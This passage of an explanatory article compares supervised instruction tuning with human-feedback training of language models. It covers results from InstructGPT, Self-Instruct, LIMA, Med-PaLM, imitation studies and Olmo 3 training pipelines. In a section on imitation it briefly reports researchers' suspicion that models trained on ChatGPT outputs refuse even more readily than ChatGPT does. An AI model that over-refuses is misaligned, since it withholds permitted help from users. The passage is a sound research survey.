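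Some of the apparent loss may be a matter of style. When the prompts included solved examples, InstructGPT scored 69.9 on SQuADv2, level with GPT-3's 69.8, and 33.3 on DROP, against GPT-3's 35.3. A few examples would not restore a lost ability to read a passage, but they could show the model that the answer should be a few words long. A full sentence scores badly on F1 for the same reason that the long reply about rice scores badly on ROUGE-L. This explanation works less well for translation, where examples raised InstructGPT's score to only 36.8, against GPT-3's 39.9.

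The paper has no benchmark scores for the FLAN-trained and T0-trained versions of GPT-3, so the two kinds of training data can't be compared on research tasks with the same base model. Separate studies allow a rough comparison on RTE, where InstructGPT scored 66.8%, Google's FLAN averaged 78.3% and the 11-billion-parameter T0 had a median of 81.2%. The prompts and base models differ, but T0 led InstructGPT by more than 14 points at one sixteenth the size, which suggests that research tasks were the better preparation for this kind of test.

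### Truthfulness and toxicity

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also measured whether human feedback made GPT-3 more truthful and less toxic. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but this advantage disappeared without the request. They didn't run these tests on the FLAN-trained or T0-trained models, so there is no evidence here that human feedback did better than research tasks on truthfulness or toxicity.

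InstructGPT and T0 were both tested on versions of WinoGender, a test for gender stereotypes. The BigScience team counted T0's correct answers, while Ouyang's team measured how evenly InstructGPT divided its probability between two versions of a sentence, one with "he" and one with "she". InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 by this measure. Its result can't be compared with T0's accuracy of 84.2%, because a model can resolve every pronoun correctly and still assign "he" a higher probability than "she" in a sentence about a mechanic.

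## Can other supervised data close the gap with human-feedback training?

People liked the FLAN-trained GPT-3 much less than InstructGPT. This may be because supervised learning, which trains a model to reproduce stored answers, is the wrong method, or because research datasets contain the wrong answers. OpenAI's demonstration-trained model beat the FLAN-trained one without reinforcement learning, so the data accounted for at least part of the gap. OpenAI kept its demonstrations private, so other researchers had to find their own supervised data.

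### Instructions that GPT-3 wrote for itself

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had the GPT-3 base model write its own training data. They started a pool with 175 tasks that they had written by hand, each with an instruction and one solved example. The pool then grew in a loop:

1. The software puts eight instructions from the pool into a prompt, six by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 adds new ones.
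2. GPT-3 labels each new task as classification or not.
3. GPT-3 writes an input and an answer for the task. In classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to fit, because otherwise most inputs had the same label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences.
4. A filter removes any instruction that is too similar to one already in the pool (a ROUGE-L score of 70 or more). The rest join the pool.

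This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 solved examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data. For comparison, they trained GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from the T0 data and on 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions.

To test the models, members of the team wrote 252 new instructions for uses such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Each person rated the answers to their own instructions on a four-level scale. GPT-3 trained on instructions it had generated did much better than GPT-3 trained on either set of research tasks. If answers with minor errors count as acceptable, it was only 5 percentage points behind InstructGPT, or about 13 of the 252 answers.

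The raters were on the team that built the method, and they agreed only moderately. But the result is hard to explain if supervised learning itself was the problem, because all three versions of GPT-3 were trained on stored answers, and the best one was trained on answers that were often wrong.

The small gap to InstructGPT is weak evidence that other supervised data can match human-feedback training. Wang, Kordi and colleagues measured the gap against text-davinci-001, the version trained without reinforcement learning, so their result shows that two kinds of supervised data performed about equally well. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was a stronger model.

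The same team also ran the models on the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks, this time with only the task definition in the prompt. This run compared InstructGPT with a GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions data, which the original Super-NaturalInstructions tests had not done.

| Model | ROUGE-L on new research tasks |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 |
| GPT-3, T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3, its own instructions | 39.9 |
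| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3, Super-NaturalInstructions data | 49.5 |
| GPT-3, its own instructions and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

With GPT-3 as the starting point on both sides, training on Super-NaturalInstructions still beat InstructGPT by almost 9 points on research tasks. Tk-Instruct's earlier lead therefore didn't come only from its T5 base model. (The untuned GPT-3 scored so low partly because it kept writing after it should have stopped, so the gains over it exaggerate how much ability the training added.)

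Adding more generated data helped little beyond about 16,000 instructions, but improving the answers helped more. Having text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers before training GPT-3 on them improved the result by 10 points. However, text-davinci-003 was itself trained with human feedback, so this result doesn't show what supervised data can do without such a model.

### One base model and twelve datasets

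*Self-Instruct* compared its new data with two older collections. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared twelve datasets. They trained a separate copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each dataset, using the same chat format, and tested the copies on benchmarks and on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 mostly open-ended instructions. For each AlpacaEval instruction, GPT-4 compares the copy's answer with one from text-davinci-003. A win rate above 50% means that GPT-4 preferred the copy to a model trained with human feedback.

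| Training data | Source of the answers | Average answer length | MMLU | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan (2022 collection) | Research datasets | 31 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Research datasets | 39 | 49.7 | 4.2 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 30.4 | 5.0 |
| Dolly | People | 91 | 45.6 | 13.7 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 65 | 45.0 | 21.9 |
| Open Assistant | People | 213 | 43.3 | 58.1 |
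| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | Chatbots, in conversations that users shared | 358 | 49.3 | 70.5 |

The lengths are apparently in tokens. Untuned LLaMA scored 42.3 on MMLU. Of the twelve datasets, the Flan data gave the highest MMLU score and the lowest win rate. ShareGPT data came within 1.3 points of it on MMLU and had a win rate 22 times as high. The base model and training method were the same, so the difference must come from the data.

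It is unclear how much of the gap reflects a difference in usefulness, because GPT-4's verdicts closely tracked the length of the answers. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the correlation between the win rate and the number of different tokens in a model's answers was 0.96. Longer answers can be better, as with the question about cooked rice. But some large differences in ability barely affect the win rate. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on ShareGPT scored 12 points higher on MMLU than the smaller model, but its win rate was only 73.6%, compared with 70.5%.

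Wang, Ivison and colleagues also had 18 researchers and students judge four of the models on 332 instructions. One model had 65 billion parameters and was trained only on human-written data, including Flan. Another had 7 billion parameters and was also trained on GPT-written answers. GPT-4 gave the smaller model a higher win rate, 48.6% against 43.4%, but the human judges found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. They did not judge the Flan-only model, but its 3.2% win rate probably overstates how poor its answers were.

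The Self-Instruct row shows the same problem. Human raters had much preferred GPT-3 trained on this data to GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions, but when LLaMA is trained on each dataset and GPT-4 is the judge, the scores are less than a point apart. Raters in *Self-Instruct* judged whether an answer did what was asked. A short answer can meet that standard and still lose to a longer one from text-davinci-003. The errors in the data may also have harmed LLaMA more than GPT-3; LLaMA's MMLU score fell by 12 points.

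Open Assistant is the most relevant dataset to the question of human feedback because people wrote its answers from scratch, and the model trained on them still won 58% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. Good conversational data therefore need not come from a chatbot. People also wrote Dolly's answers, but these were less than half as long, and the model trained on them did far worse.

No dataset was best at everything. Training on ShareGPT lowered LLaMA's score on questions in eleven languages from 43.2 to 30.5, while Flan raised it to 47.2. A mixture called TÜLU, which combined Flan and other human-written data with three sets of GPT answers, had the best average. Its win rate was lower than ShareGPT's, 56.5% against 70.5%, but it scored 13 points higher on grade-school mathematics and 15 points higher on the multilingual questions. Templated task data was therefore still useful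 as part of a mixture. ChatGPT still beat the largest TÜLU model on almost every test, with a win rate of 83.6% against 61.8%.

### A thousand good examples

If the kind of answer matters so much, a small set of excellent answers might be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 400 from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote the prompts and answers for another 200, in the tone of a helpful assistant. The last 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, one from each of 50 tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing, and they edited some to match the style of the rest.

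Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts.

| Other model | LIMA's answer was better or equally good |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |

The percentages above include ties. The crowdworkers preferred text-davinci-003 over LIMA in 35% of cases and GPT-4 over LIMA in 57%. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

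Zhou and colleagues explain this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They propose that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. A small amount of later training should then be enough. Their best evidence is an experiment with conversations. LIMA had no dialogues in its training data, and 15 of its 42 replies in test conversations failed. After the team added 30 dialogues, only 1 of 46 failed. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model much about the world, but they can teach it to take earlier messages into account.

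In further tests with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Stack Exchange's varied questions also worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something.

LIMA's 65% result doesn't show that 1,000 examples can replace human feedback, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from different base models and LLaMA may have supplied part of the advantage. Isolating the effect of the training method would require applying human feedback to the same LLaMA model. Members of the LIMA team also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the writers of the training prompts had been in close contact with the writers of the test prompts.

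LIMA's data also reflected human preferences. Its Stack Exchange answers were the top-rated ones for their questions, with a score of at least 10 from the sites' users. Like the rankings by paid labelers in InstructGPT's training, these votes helped steer the model toward answers people preferred, but they were used to select the examples beforehand instead of supplying a reward.

LIMA had weaknesses that a preference test on ordinary prompts would hardly reveal. Zhou and colleagues call it less robust than commercial models, since unlucky random sampling of its words or a hostile prompt can produce a poor answer. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and most of its unsafe responses came when the harmful purpose was implicit. For example, when asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to make it sleep, it recommended a drug.

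### Forty answers from doctors

Google tested a similar idea with its medical model Med-PaLM, starting from Flan-PaLM, which had already been instruction-tuned. Flan-PaLM was very good at the kind of question found in research datasets, correctly answering 67.6% of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 17 points above the previous best. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) then asked it 140 questions that members of the public might ask, such as how serious atrial fibrillation is. Clinicians rated its long answers alongside answers by other clinicians, without being told where each came from.

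The team produced Med-PaLM by prompt tuning on 40 example answers from a panel of clinicians. Prompt tuning is the method from the FLAN paper that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Some of the figures below come from the preprint by Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022).

| Clinicians' judgement of the answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
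| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Missing important information | 47.2% | 15.1% | – |
| Contains wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

Forty examples can't have taught Flan-PaLM much medicine, and its weights didn't change, so it must already have had most of the knowledge in these better answers. Its instruction tuning had prepared it to choose the right option but not to write a full and careful reply. This fits the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis well.

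The last row also fits it, though the result is less favorable. Wrong content did not become rarer and may have become slightly more common, possibly because fuller answers have more room for mistakes, though the difference is only about four answers out of 140. A new style can make an answer more complete and less likely to cause harm, but it can't correct a factual error that the model learned in pretraining. Only one clinician rated each answer, and Singhal and colleagues did not compare Med-PaLM with a model trained on human feedback.

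### Style without substance

When a model is taught style, people may mistake it for ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from ShareGPT. They were surprised at first by how good the results looked. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of their best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

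Benchmarks gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, training on ChatGPT's conversations made LLaMA worse.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The models had, however, learned its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the model trained on the most data 81%. In one example, an imitation model explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the facts completely wrong. Raters without the relevant knowledge could easily miss such errors, which weakens the evidence from human preferences for every model in this comparison, including LIMA.

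Part of the drop on Natural Questions may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with the benchmarks. Wang, Ivison and colleagues disagree with their broader conclusion. When they trained LLaMA on ShareGPT, its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 14.5 to 27.0, even though the original and the trained model both received eight solved examples that showed the expected format. They think imitation can improve a model's abilities if the data covers a wide enough range of skills. Both teams agree that a better base model helps a great deal.

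Imitation also complicates the comparison with human feedback. Alpaca, GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT all contain answers from models that OpenAI had trained on human preferences, so a model trained on them learns indirectly from human feedback. The effect shows up on a test that prompts models for hateful statements about groups of people. Untuned LLaMA 13B produced toxic outputs 82.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% after training on Flan and 1.2% after training on GPT4-Alpaca. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that the imitating models copied ChatGPT's refusals and refuse even more readily than ChatGPT does.

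Open Assistant's human-written conversations had almost the same effect, bringing the figure down to 5.2%. Another way to avoid imitation is to start from text that people have already written. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, treated web documents as answers and had a model write an instruction for each, much as a reversed template does with a dataset record. The model then selected the best pairs for further training. The resulting LLaMA outperformed every other LLaMA-based model on the AlpacaEval leaderboard that had not been trained on answers from a stronger model such as ChatGPT or GPT-4.

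### Supervised training as the first of several stages

Recent open models use supervised data and preferences together. The TÜLU project's third version, Tülu 3, set a pattern that the Allen Institute for AI adopted for its open model OLMo 2. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on prompts and answers, with 939,344 prompts for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.
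2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.
3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for example the result of a mathematics problem.

DPO does the job of InstructGPT's reward model and reinforcement learning in a single step. For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, it minimises

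−log σ(β × [log(p(a | x) / p₀(a | x)) − log(p(b | x) / p₀(b | x))])

Here *p* is the model in training, p₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from p₀. At the start *p* equals p₀ and the bracket is 0. If training doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*, the bracket rises to log 4, or about 1.4, and the loss falls. Supervised training can only make a stored answer more probable, while DPO also makes a particular bad answer less probable, using information that a collection of good answers doesn't contain.

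The Allen Institute's next report, *Olmo 3* (2025), records gains at each of the three stages for its reasoning model. The later stages therefore improved the model even after supervised training on a very large dataset. The gains don't show what the same effort put into more supervised data would have achieved. The order of the stages varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with a separate alignment stage. One line of Olmo 3 models is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning.

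Training with verifiable rewards relies on known correct answers, as FLAN's classification tasks did. But the model now writes its own solution and learns from whether the final answer is correct, whereas FLAN trained it to reproduce the stored text.

The supervised stage still depends on other post-trained models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists the training data sources for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The conversational version started from the reasoning version and trained on about 2.2 million more examples, with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among others. As reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the conversational data includes 302,406 examples from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with language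 models, and only 7,132 from Open Assistant. With data like this, it is no longer possible to tell what supervised learning would achieve without human feedback, including feedback used to train the models that wrote the answers.

Two million examples is also far more than LIMA's thousand, and researchers still disagree about how many a model needs. *PIKA* (2025) argues that models learn little from large collections of easy prompts and that difficult prompts matter more. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) reports improvements from training on a million instructions that a model wrote from web documents, and these improvements continued as the team used more of the web. Both papers could be right, since the second team also designed its instructions to be complex and varied.

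### Templates for a whole pretraining corpus

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel (who had worked on T5 and T0) and Callison-Burch (2026) move templates from fine-tuning into pretraining. They argue that older templated datasets are narrow and unrealistic because they rely on a small number of academic tasks and templates. They collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing instruction data, including FLAN, and turned them into about 18 million templates by replacing names and other specific details with slots.

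Software then matches each pretraining document with templates that the document's text could fill and answer. A small model fills the slots and writes the answer, at least 80% of which must be copied from the document. A second model grades the pairs on a five-point scale and discards those below 4, leaving more than a billion. Web documents replace FLAN's dataset records, and the templates come from users' questions.

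Patel and colleagues trained models from scratch on such pairs alone and compared them with models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents. The instruction-trained models did better on three benchmarks of free-form answers and also beat models trained on other kinds of rewritten web text. One of these alternatives, Instruction Pre-Training, generated its pairs with a model trained on academic question-answering datasets.

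This is a gain over ordinary pretraining, but the comparison doesn't include human-feedback training. It also depends on a post-trained model, because Llama 3.3 70B Instruct produced the examples from which the smaller models learned to write templates and answers.
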